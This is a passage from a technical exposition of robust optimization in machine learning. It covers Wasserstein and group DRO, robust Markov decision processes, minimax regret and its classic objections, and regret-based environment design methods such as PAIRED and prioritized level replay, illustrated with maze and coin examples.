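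A cap also limits how much protection rare cases get. If the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 100,000, then with k = 10 such mazes make up at most one in 10,000 of the worst distribution. A corner-runner loses at most 0.0001 by ignoring them, which is still far too little to affect most training runs.

### Wasserstein balls

For the set to cover situations that training never contained, the developer has to define a distance d that measures how similar two situations are. For mazes, d might be the number of squares the cheese has moved. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

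Suppose that every training maze has the cheese in the corner. Every distribution in a KL ball around the training distribution also has the cheese in the corner, however large the radius. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 contains a distribution in which 10% of mazes have the cheese one square from the corner, and another in which 1% have it ten squares away. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that the method reduces to the average over the training sample when the radius is zero, and to guarding against the single worst situation when the radius is as large as the greatest distance between any two situations.

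As with CVaR, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, here a price λ per unit of distance:

$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\Lambda)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(f;z)\big] = \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{z'}\big(\ell(f;z')-\lambda\, d(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Each training example z moves to the nearby situation z′ where the loss minus a penalty for distance is highest. In practice, the developer alters training examples to make them harder, then trains on the altered versions. Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO with adversarial training, which similarly trains a model on examples altered to mislead it. To reach beyond the training data this way, the developer must be able to find the worst z′ and know the right answer there. Changing a few pixels in a photograph leaves its label the same, but moving a wall in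 a maze may change the best route.

### Known groups

Sometimes the developer already suspects which feature a model will wrongly rely on. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training data into groups by that feature and the correct label, and allow the test distribution to be any mixture of the groups. One of their datasets contains 4,795 photographs of birds. Most show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, and only 56 show a waterbird against land. The two types of bird and two types of background define four groups, and P_g is the distribution of examples within group g.

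As with mixtures of levels, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group:

$$\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f;z)\big] = \max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f;z)\big]$$

Here q is a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set is wide enough to include a world where every bird is a waterbird on land, but it cannot single out the blurriest or mislabeled photographs within a group. A group's size doesn't matter, so the one-in-100,000 maze would count as much as any other group if the developer had made it its own group. The developer needs group labels to train the model but not to use it.

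Training could in principle find the worst group at each step and learn only from that. Sagawa and colleagues tried an earlier algorithm that did this and found it unstable in some settings. Theirs shifts the weights gradually:

1. Start with some initial model and an equal weight q_g on each group.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw one training example from it.
3. Compute the model's loss on that example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
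4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Adjust the model by a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example, with the size of the step multiplied by the group's weight.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After one update each, the weights move from 50/50 to about 48/52. After fifty updates each, the weights would be about 2/98 if the losses stayed constant. But the heavier weight makes the model learn faster from the second group, so that group's loss falls. If the process settles, every group that still has weight has the same loss, and no other group has a higher one.

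The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. When the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, Sagawa and colleagues average the models produced during training and prove a bound on the gap between that average's worst-group loss and the best possible one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. It also grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so cutting the data into hundreds of groups for safety weakens the guarantee. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. In the large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained, the gains on the worst group came mostly when they also kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

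If the losses are convex, a developer could replace the moving weights with a fixed amount of oversampling, because minimizing the average loss on some fixed distribution in the set always leads to the same model. This is the counterpart of Wald's theorem that every undominated policy is best for some prior. However, finding that distribution requires solving the robust problem. For non-convex losses, the right distribution may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the robust model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0. Wald's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that the chooser can randomize between policies, which a developer who deploys one network cannot do.

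### Robust Markov decision processes

The sets above treat a whole level as a single case with a single return. But an agent makes a sequence of decisions, and it may be uncertain about what each action does. The standard model of such decisions is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, moves to a next state s′ with fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and collects a reward r(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the transition probabilities could be any member of a set 𝒫, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over 𝒫.

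*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof that, for a general set of possible transition probabilities, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be as hard as the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a road network has a route that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. In the proof, the agent earns a reward only in its home state, so the worst transition probabilities keep it away for as long as possible. The longest delay the set could allow is a complete tour of all the other states, and the worst-case return reaches the corresponding limit only if such a tour exists.

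The usual remedy is to assume that the set is *rectangular*. In an s-rectangular set, the worst case can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of those out of any other state. In an sa-rectangular set, it can choose them independently for each pair of state and action. The hard problem then breaks up into one small problem per state. Writing v(s) for the best worst-case return from state s, and 𝒫_s for the options in that state, the values satisfy

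$$v(s) = \max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\,|\,s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\big)$$

An iterative method solves this equation. It starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side in every state, and repeats with the results as the new guess. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 passes cut it by a factor of 100. Each pass also solves the inner minimization in every state, which takes little computation for common uncertainty sets such as KL balls around the estimated probabilities.

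The independence assumption is usually false, and it makes the guarantee too pessimistic. For example, a floor has one coefficient of friction, but a rectangular set lets it be slippery wherever the robot needs to brake and sticky wherever the robot needs to slide.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much a rectangular set can lower the guaranteed return. Put as a story, a trader goes to one of two towns with equal chances, and p is the probability of rain. In the first town, selling hats earns 1 if it is dry and 0 if it rains, and anything else loses 1. In the second, she can stay indoors and earn 0, or sell umbrellas, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it is dry. If p is the same in both towns, she should always sell hats in the first and sell umbrellas half of the time in the second. Her expected earnings are ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼, whatever p is, because rain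 lowers her expected hat earnings by as much as it raises her expected umbrella earnings. A rectangular set lets p differ between the towns, so it allows certain rain in the first and certain sunshine in the second. Hats then earn 0 and umbrellas lose 1, so the most she can guarantee is 0.

Rectangular sets can also make it pointless to learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which. It can choose at random the first time and then stick with the action that works, which guarantees a return of 4.29 when γ = 0.9. If the set also includes every probability in between, the worst case is that both actions work half of the time. There is then nothing to learn, and the guarantee falls to 2.37. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that when a rectangular set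 is closed and convex (it includes every blend of its members), some policy that ignores the past does as well in the worst case as any other. With such a set, testing the floor before setting off would not improve a robot's guarantee.

The rectangularity assumption is hard to avoid. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Grand-Clément showed that this state-by-state method works in general only for s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. Where it works for another set, an equivalent rectangular set gives the same answers. In their review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Ou and Bi note that rectangular models are conservative, while non-rectangular ones are NP-hard to solve in general, so no efficient method for them is known or expected.

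Some special cases lie in between. One, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states whose transition probabilities can differ from their estimates. Another makes all the transition probabilities depend on a few shared factors that vary independently, and it can still be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about the rewards.

Optimizing for the average case can also be computationally hard. Under domain randomization, the agent stays in one unknown world for each whole attempt and can benefit from learning about it. Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best average return in this setting is intractable in general, even with only two possible worlds.

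## The case for minimizing the largest regret

The objectives in the last section all score a policy by its return or loss, so a situation in which no policy can do well may determine which policy ranks first, as the nearly hopeless maze did in the three-policy table. Savage raised this problem in a 1951 article and proposed minimax regret as an alternative. The economist Charles Manski quotes the article's main complaint in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Savage called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would change what someone using the rule does.

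### A ladder and a drug trial

In his book, Savage illustrates the complaint with a man who is about to use a ladder when he realizes it may be defective. Replacing it costs him 1 whatever its condition. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it is not. Suppose he can test the ladder for free, and the test is right 95% of the time. (Savage gives no figure for the test.) He could use the ladder if it passes and replace it if it fails.

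| Policy | Defective | Sound | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new one | −1 | −1 | **−1** | 2 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Follow the test | −1.45 | 0.9 | −1.45 | **0.45** |
| *Best attainable* | *−1* | *1* | | |

Under the worst-case rule, he throws the ladder away without looking at the test result. If the ladder is defective, he can't do better than −1, and only buying a new one guarantees that much. A more accurate test wouldn't help unless it were perfect. Regret subtracts the unavoidable loss of 1, leaving only the harm done by wrong decisions, which the test reduces.

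Manski gives a medical example. Suppose an established treatment cures half of all patients, and a planner runs a trial of a new one whose cure rate could be anything. She must choose a rule for using the results before she sees them. Never switching guarantees a cure rate of 50%. Any sensible rule that sometimes switches will occasionally do so after a lucky trial of a worse treatment, so it guarantees less than 50%. The worst-case rule is therefore never to switch, even if the new treatment cures all 1,000 patients in the trial. The minimax-regret rule is close to the common-sense rule of adopting the new treatment if it cures more than half of them.

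Minimax regret can lead to the same absurdity in other problems. Manski credits the economist Jörg Stoye with showing that it makes the planner ignore the data when patients differ in some continuous measurement and the planner assumes nothing about how outcomes at different values are related. If the measurement is exact blood pressure, nobody in the trial has the same reading as a new patient, so the trial has no bearing on her treatment.

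The rule also makes no use of what the chooser knows about the odds. In 1954, Savage considered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and declining it each have a regret of 1 in one of the two outcomes, so the minimax-regret choice is to toss a fair coin. Savage expected his readers to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment. He found the rule acceptable mainly when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the other options put at risk. Easy observations, like the test of the ladder, often make that regret small.

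Someone who has some idea of the odds can use that information without committing to a single prior. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a rule that takes a set of distributions, computes a policy's average regret under each, and ranks policies by the highest of these averages. The rule is the average-case objective when the set contains one distribution, and minimax regret when it contains every distribution. They also give each distribution a weight that falls as evidence against that distribution builds up.

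Suppose a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls downstairs and doesn't know whether it has broken one or ten. If it continues, its return is 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second. If it goes back, its return is 0. It can also open the box and count the broken cupcakes before choosing, which guarantees the right choice but lowers its return by 4,999. A robot that maximizes its average return counts if the two cases are equally likely, but goes back if the chance of ten broken cupcakes is 51% and continues if that chance is 49%. A robot that minimizes its largest regret counts whatever the probabilities, because its largest regret is then 4,999, compared with 10,000 for either of the other actions.

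### Levels that nobody can solve

The flaw Savage found in the worst-case rule does more harm when a second program, called an adversary, chooses an agent's training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary's score rises as the agent's return falls. An adversary that can place walls gets the highest possible score by walling off the cheese. Nothing the agent learns can lower that score, so training never pushes the adversary to build any other kind of level.

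If the adversary's score is the agent's regret instead, a level can never be worth more to it than the best return available there:

$$0 \;\le\; G(\pi;\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta)$$

An impossible, walled-off maze offers no return, so it has no regret, and the nearly hopeless maze can never have a regret above 0.1. If we add an impossible maze to the original three, the all-rounder's returns are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, and its regrets are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. An adversary that lowers return picks one of the last two mazes, and an adversary that raises regret picks any of the first three. As the agent becomes more competent, the return-lowering adversary favors the impossible maze more strongly. If the all-rounder becomes perfect in every maze that can be solved, its returns are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, and this adversary picks the impossible maze every time.

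Something similar happened when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on low-return mazes. Dennis and colleagues based their training method, PAIRED, on regret partly to avoid this.

Regret also has a weakness, because it compares the agent with the best policy for each maze separately. Suppose two mazes look identical until the mouse has chosen a door, and the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The best policy for each maze earns 1. A mouse that picks a door at random has a regret of 0.5 in each, and no policy can have lower regret in both. An adversary that tries to raise regret could keep returning to these mazes after the agent has learned all it can from them, much as the other adversary keeps returning to walled-off cheese.

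### Noise that no model can remove

In supervised learning, random noise in the data plays the part of the unsolvable maze. Agarwal and Zhang call their version of the objective Minimax Regret Optimization (MRO). Write L(f; P) for the average loss of model f on distribution P. MRO chooses the model that solves

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{P\in U}\;\Big[L(f;P) - \min_{f'} L(f';P)\Big]$$

where U is the set of possible test distributions. DRO solves the same problem without the subtracted term.

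Their main example extends the coin from the opening section by letting the chance μ of a 1 be anything from 0.5 to 1. A guess of f has an average squared error of f² − 2μf + μ, and the best guess, f = μ, has one of μ(1 − μ). Subtracting the second from the first leaves a regret of (f − μ)². DRO chooses f = 0.5, and MRO chooses f = 0.75.

| Chance of a 1 | Lowest possible loss | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 0.75 | Regret of 0.5 | Regret of 0.75 |
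|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The fair coin has the most noise, so it alone determines the DRO model's guess. When the coin always lands on 1, the DRO model still guesses 0.5, and its regret is four times the MRO model's largest regret. Agarwal and Zhang point out that the DRO model is better when the true chance of a 1 is below 0.625, so MRO is better only on the largest regret, the quantity it minimizes.

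*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) makes the same point about experiments at several sites, where the effect of a treatment varies from person to person. Minimizing the largest squared error across the sites can produce a model that fits a few noisy sites at the expense of the rest.

The amount of noise that regret removes depends on the benchmark. Agarwal and Zhang compare a model with the best single model for each distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) distinguishes this *ex-ante* regret from *ex-post* regret, whose benchmark can also use the outcome of each case. In the coin example, a benchmark that can use the result of every toss has no loss, so ex-post regret equals the loss, and minimizing its largest value again gives a guess of 0.5.

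A developer has only a training sample, so Agarwal and Zhang also prove a bound for the model f̂ that she gets by solving the MRO problem on n training examples. It holds under these conditions:

- Every distribution in U is a reweighting of the training distribution that makes no example more than B times as frequent.
- The loss on any example lies between 0 and 1, and changes gradually as the prediction changes.
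- U is a finite list, and the class of models is not too complex.

Then, writing G(f; P) for the regret of f on P, and for n well above B, with high probability

$$\max_{P\in U} G(\hat f;P) \;\le\; \min_f \max_{P\in U} G(f;P) + O\!\left(\sqrt{B/n}\right)$$

The last term omits constants and factors that depend on the length of the list and the complexity of the model class. If the developer lets examples become 100 times as frequent, she needs about 100 times as much data to keep this term the same size. The other term on the right is the best that any model in the class can do. If no model has low regret on every distribution in U, the bound guarantees little.

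The corresponding bound for DRO limits loss instead of regret. If U includes a fair coin, the bound guarantees only that loss is at most about 0.25 on every distribution in U, which is weak for a coin that always lands on 1. For squared loss and a convex model class, the error term for MRO shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Agarwal and Zhang give a case in which the worst-case loss of DRO approaches its best value no faster than 1/√n. Regret is easier to estimate than loss because noise that affects two models alike on the same examples largely cancels when their losses are subtracted.

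These results don't show how often DRO's regret is much too high. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) answers that question for linear models that predict several numbers from several inputs, when the test distribution lies within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. For very small shifts, ordinary least squares, DRO and MRO all come within a constant factor of the lowest possible regret. For larger shifts, least squares can have unlimited regret, and DRO's regret can exceed the lowest possible by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. With 100 of each, that factor is at least ten, up to a constant. But when a model predicts only a few numbers, DRO matches the best possible rate, so minimizing regret instead gains at most a constant factor.

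### When an irrelevant option changes the choice

In 1954 Chernoff published the objection behind Savage's joke about the butcher. The earlier example of the policy that could force the door illustrated it, and a smaller example with two states of the world shows how it works. Option a yields 6 in the first state and 2 in the second, while option b yields 3 and 4. A third option, c, yields 0 and 8 but may not be available.

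| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2 | **2** | 6 |
| b | 3 | 4 | 3 | **4** |
| c | 0 | 8 | | 6 |

Without c, minimax regret picks a. Adding c raises the best attainable payoff in state 2 from 4 to 8, so a's regret there rises from 2 to 6 and b's from 0 to 4, and the choice switches to b. This violates an axiom called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: someone who picks a over b should not switch to b because of an option that she doesn't take. (The example assumes that she can't randomize. A coin toss between a and c would average 3 and 5, which beats b, but Savage shows that the reversal can also happen when randomizing is allowed.)

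*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a new option with suitable costs. A consultant who draws up the list of options could therefore steer a client who uses the rule toward a particular choice.

One reply is that c is relevant because it shows that a payoff of 8 is possible in state 2, which matters to someone who wants to be close to the best attainable result in every state. Savage notes that the reversal looks natural when a group uses the rule to reach a compromise. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that goose is also available.

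The effect of adding options is also limited. A new option changes the regret of existing ones only if it raises the best attainable payoff in some state, so an option that is never strictly best leaves their regret unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the *decoy effect*, in which adding a plainly worse product makes a similar one look more attractive. For the same reason, a developer can't change which policy is chosen by adding bad policies to the comparison, but she can change it by giving the mouse a new ability, such as climbing walls, even if the chosen policy never climbs.

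The most informative reply comes from work on axioms. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates two of the axioms Stoye uses to characterize minimax regret. One is the property that rules out decoys. The other, called independence, requires that a choice stay the same if it takes effect only with some fixed probability and something unrelated happens otherwise.

Worst-case return breaks this second axiom. With only a and b available, it picks b, because b's lowest payoff is 3 and a's is 2. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the choice counts, and that if it doesn't, the person gets 0 in state 1 and 8 in state 2 whichever option she picked. Her average payoffs are then 3 and 5 if she picks a, and 1.5 and 6 if she picks b. The worst-case rule now picks a, although the toss affects both options in the same way. The toss halves every regret, so minimax regret picks a both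 times.

Expected utility satisfies both independence axioms but requires a prior. Of the rules that don't, worst-case return ignores irrelevant options but is sensitive to payoffs the chooser can't affect, whereas minimax regret ignores those payoffs but is sensitive to irrelevant options. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses violations of the irrelevant-alternatives axiom to define when a person is uncertain about the probabilities.

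Chernoff listed properties that an objective rule should have and found that no rule had all of them. When he dropped one property, the only rule left was to treat all states as equally likely. That rule depends heavily on how the developer divides up the states, as the example of the maze with nine wall colors showed. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) uses a list of eight properties and proves that a variant of minimax regret has all of them, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions.

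### Finding the best attainable return

Calculating regret requires a benchmark, and Agarwal and Zhang describe a way to get one for a finite list of distributions. The developer first trains a reference model for each distribution, on data reweighted to match it, and records its loss. She then reweights the distributions over many rounds, much as Sagawa and colleagues reweight groups. However, her weights grow with regret instead of loss, and in each round she trains a new model on the weighted mixture instead of taking one gradient step. At the end she keeps the model whose largest regret is smallest.

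Computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions on the list, because each one needs its own reference model. The theory also requires up to n² rounds for n training examples, and each round trains a model from start to finish. With 10,000 examples, that is up to 100 million rounds, though fewer may be enough.

When the set of distributions is infinite, as in a divergence ball, the developer can't train a reference model for each one in advance. She has to search for the worst distribution and the best model for it at the same time. The dual formulas in the last section simplify the search over distributions for any one reference model, but she also has to find the reference model that maximizes the result, and that search can have many local peaks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* acknowledges this difficulty and identifies a special case in which the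 regret is the larger of two easily computed quantities.

Linear regression is another exception. Nietert and Kuhn turn MRO into a convex problem, which standard software can solve exactly. They also show that a developer can get the same guarantee, up to a constant factor, without computing regret, by minimizing the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on how strongly the model can amplify a change in its inputs. Nobody has shown that such a shortcut exists for neural networks in general.

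For most agents, the developer has to use the best return some other policy achieves in place of the optimal return. If that policy falls short of the optimum by 0.3, the estimated regret is too low by 0.3. The corner-runner's true regret in the rare maze is 1.0, but if the other policy never finds the cheese there either, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for a maze no policy can solve.

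## How training levels are chosen to raise regret

To keep an agent's largest regret small, a developer has to train it on levels where its regret is high, but she usually can't list those levels in advance. Dennis and colleagues call the automatic search for useful training levels *unsupervised environment design* (UED). The developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. An adversary fills in those settings to make a level, and changes its choices as the agent learns.

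A UED method is a rule that assigns each policy a distribution over levels. Domain randomization assigns every policy the same uniform distribution, and worst-case training assigns each policy the level where its return is lowest. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for finite problems, any ranking of policies that meets two weak conditions is equivalent to ranking them by average return under some such rule. A policy whose lowest return exceeds another's highest must rank above it, and policies certain to earn the same return must tie. Minimax regret meets both conditions, but its rule uses each policy's highest-regret level, which training can only approximate.

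### A game with regret as the payoff

Suppose the agent picks a policy and the adversary picks a level. The adversary's score is the agent's regret in that level, and the agent's score is the negative of that regret. Both may choose at random, so the adversary's choice is a distribution over levels. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither player can improve its score by changing only its own choice.

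Let π* and Λ* be such a pair, and let v be the average regret of π* over Λ*. The adversary can't gain by switching to another level, so π* has a regret of at most v in every level. The agent can't gain by switching policies, so every other policy π has an average regret of at least v over Λ*. A policy's largest regret is never below its average regret, and therefore

$$\max_{\theta} G(\pi^*;\theta) \;\le\; v \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda^*}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta)$$

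π* is a minimax-regret policy because no policy has a smaller maximum regret. For a fixed distribution of levels, ranking policies by average regret is the same as ranking them by average return, so the agent can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and only the adversary needs an estimate of regret.

The argument describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. In the two mazes that look identical until the mouse has chosen a door, both players choose a side by coin toss at equilibrium, and the regret is 0.5. But if the mouse always takes the left door, the adversary does best by always putting the cheese behind the right one. The mouse then learns to go right, the adversary switches sides, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes that even when training reaches an equilibrium, it is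 hard to tell. It suggests checking whether the adversary's average regret has levelled off, though that can also happen because the adversary is stuck.

### When minimax regret solves every solvable level

Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, under three conditions:

- Every return counts as either a success or a failure, and the lowest success is above the highest failure.
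- The returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure.
- Some single policy succeeds in every level where any policy does.

The policy in the last condition has regret smaller than the gap in every level, because its regret is at most the spread among successes in a solvable level and at most the spread among failures in an unsolvable one. A policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there, so it can't be the minimax-regret choice.

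The average-case objective gives no such guarantee. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, a safe policy earns 75 in each of five levels. Each of five risky policies earns 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. Under any prior over the levels, at least one risky policy averages 80 or more, so the average-case objective never picks the safe one. Minimax regret picks the safe policy because its largest regret is 25, while each risky policy's is 100.

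This works only if the agent can't randomize between policies. An agent that picks one of the risky policies at random averages 80 in every level, so its largest regret is 20. That is lower than the safe policy's largest regret, even though the agent fails one time in five. The theorem's first condition excludes such mixtures because some of them average 50, which is neither a success nor a failure. But the equilibrium argument generally needs players that can randomize.

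The condition on spreads is also hard to meet. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent that reaches the goal after M of its 250 steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/250, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0. Rewards for success therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, but the lowest is only 0.1 above the reward for failure. A policy that takes 200 steps to reach a goal 10 steps away has a regret of 0.684, while a policy that never reaches a goal 150 steps away has a regret of 0.46. Under this reward, minimax regret can therefore rank a policy that fails in a long maze above one that succeeds slowly in a short maze.

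### PAIRED

To estimate regret without knowing the best policy, Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and use its return as the benchmark. They call the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). The protagonist is the agent the developer wants, and the antagonist is the benchmark. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with three untrained networks, for the adversary, the protagonist and the antagonist.
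2. The adversary builds a level by placing one object at a time.
3. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
4. Estimate the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. Update the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose the antagonist plays a new maze four times, with the maze reward above. It reaches the cheese after 50, 75 and 100 steps and fails once, which earns it 0.82, 0.73, 0.64 and 0. The protagonist also plays four times but reaches the cheese only once, after 150 steps, so it earns 0.46 on that try and averages 0.115. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average, or 0.82 − 0.115 = 0.705. If 0.705 is more than the adversary usually scores, the update makes it more likely to place walls as it did here.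 The update also makes each agent more likely to repeat the moves that led to the cheese. If the shortest route takes 40 steps, the best attainable return is 0.856 and the true regret is 0.741, so the estimate is slightly low.

Once the protagonist also reaches the cheese in 50 steps every time, the regret estimate for this maze drops to zero and the adversary has to find another. A maze with the cheese walled off scores zero from the start. Among mazes where the protagonist fails, easier ones score higher. If the antagonist finds the cheese in 20 steps and the protagonist never does, the adversary scores 0.928, compared with 0.64 if the antagonist takes 100 steps. Training therefore tends to start with the simplest mazes the protagonist can't solve and move to harder ones as the protagonist improves.

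In step 5, either agent can also learn from the maze's ordinary reward, since raising its own return moves the regret estimate in the direction that agent is trained to move it. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect that regret is a noisier signal because it depends on how well the other agent played.

With three players, an equilibrium alone no longer guarantees minimax regret. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist are both corner-runners, and the adversary always puts the cheese in the corner. Neither runner gains by changing, because both already reach the cheese. The adversary doesn't gain by moving it, because both runners would then miss it and the difference in their returns would stay at zero. This is an equilibrium, but the protagonist's regret is 1.0 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues rule out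 such cases by assuming that the antagonist and adversary do as well against the protagonist as they could by changing together. Without that assumption, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in 2020 on a grid with 169 free cells. The adversary placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The agent saw only a 5×5 patch of the grid, so it had to search for the goal. They compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a worst-case adversary, which was the same adversary trained without an antagonist and rewarded for lowering the protagonist's return. The routes needed to solve PAIRED's mazes kept getting longer during training, but those in the other methods' mazes did not.

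The agents then attempted, without further training, mazes that people had designed. Each method was trained in five separate runs, and the agents from each run made ten attempts at each maze. In a spiral labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, the worst-case agents in 10% and the domain-randomized agents in none. In a maze full of dead ends, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once its pushes could match the robot's own strength, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

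*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the domain-randomization baseline in the earlier maze comparison used 25 blocks, half of PAIRED's allowance. When both methods had 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization, which solved nearly all the test mazes after about 500 million training steps. Random mazes with that many blocks were already complex enough to teach the agent to search. PAIRED also trailed when both methods had 25 blocks. These results undercut the claim that PAIRED beats domain randomization, but not its advantage over the worst-case adversary, whose agents solved almost nothing in either study.

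### Why the adversary is hard to train

PAIRED's adversary is also a reinforcement learner, and its task is harder than the mouse's. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The adversary gets a single reward after it has finished the whole level, so it is hard to tell which of its choices led to that reward. The reward for the same maze changes as the two agents learn. And a maze has at least 169 settings, which can be combined in far too many ways to explore thoroughly.

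They observed two failures that follow from this. In mazes, the adversary's choices narrowed to a small set of designs before training ended. In a car-racing simulator, the adversary found tracks on which the protagonist did badly and the antagonist did well, and the protagonist never caught up. The adversary was still rewarded for this gap on very simple tracks, so the tracks became simpler instead of harder. After five million steps, the protagonist couldn't drive a plain round track that the antagonist, trained by the same algorithm on the same tracks, drove easily.

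### Replaying the best random levels

One way around these problems is to choose levels without training an adversary. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) draw levels at random and have the agent revisit those from which it seems to have most left to learn. Their method, prioritized level replay (PLR), scores each level by the size of the agent's errors in predicting the return it will collect from its current state, since a large error suggests that it has something to learn. They didn't design PLR to minimize regret. Combined with another method, PLR raised test returns by over 76% relative to standard baselines on Procgen, a set of games that generate their own levels. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that PLR significantly narrowed the gap between training and test returns in 7 of the 16 games on its own, and in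 10 when combined with another method.

Jiang and colleagues later modified PLR so that the equilibrium argument applies to it. Their version, *robust PLR*, keeps a buffer of several thousand levels and repeats these steps:

1. Toss a coin (they used a fair one in their experiments).
2. On heads, generate a random level and have the agent play it, but don't update the agent.
3. On tails, pick a level from the buffer, have the agent play it, and update the agent on the result.
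4. Score the level by an estimate of regret.
5. If the level is new and the buffer is full, swap it for the buffered level that is least likely to come up for replay, provided that the new one has a higher score.

A level's chance of replay depends on its score and on how long ago the agent last played it, because scores become outdated as the agent changes. Suppose the buffer holds three levels with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which the agent last played 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. If score counts for 70% and age for 30%, their chances are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28. The lowest-scoring level is slightly more likely to be replayed than the middle one because its score is the most out of date. Recent work such as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still combines score and age.

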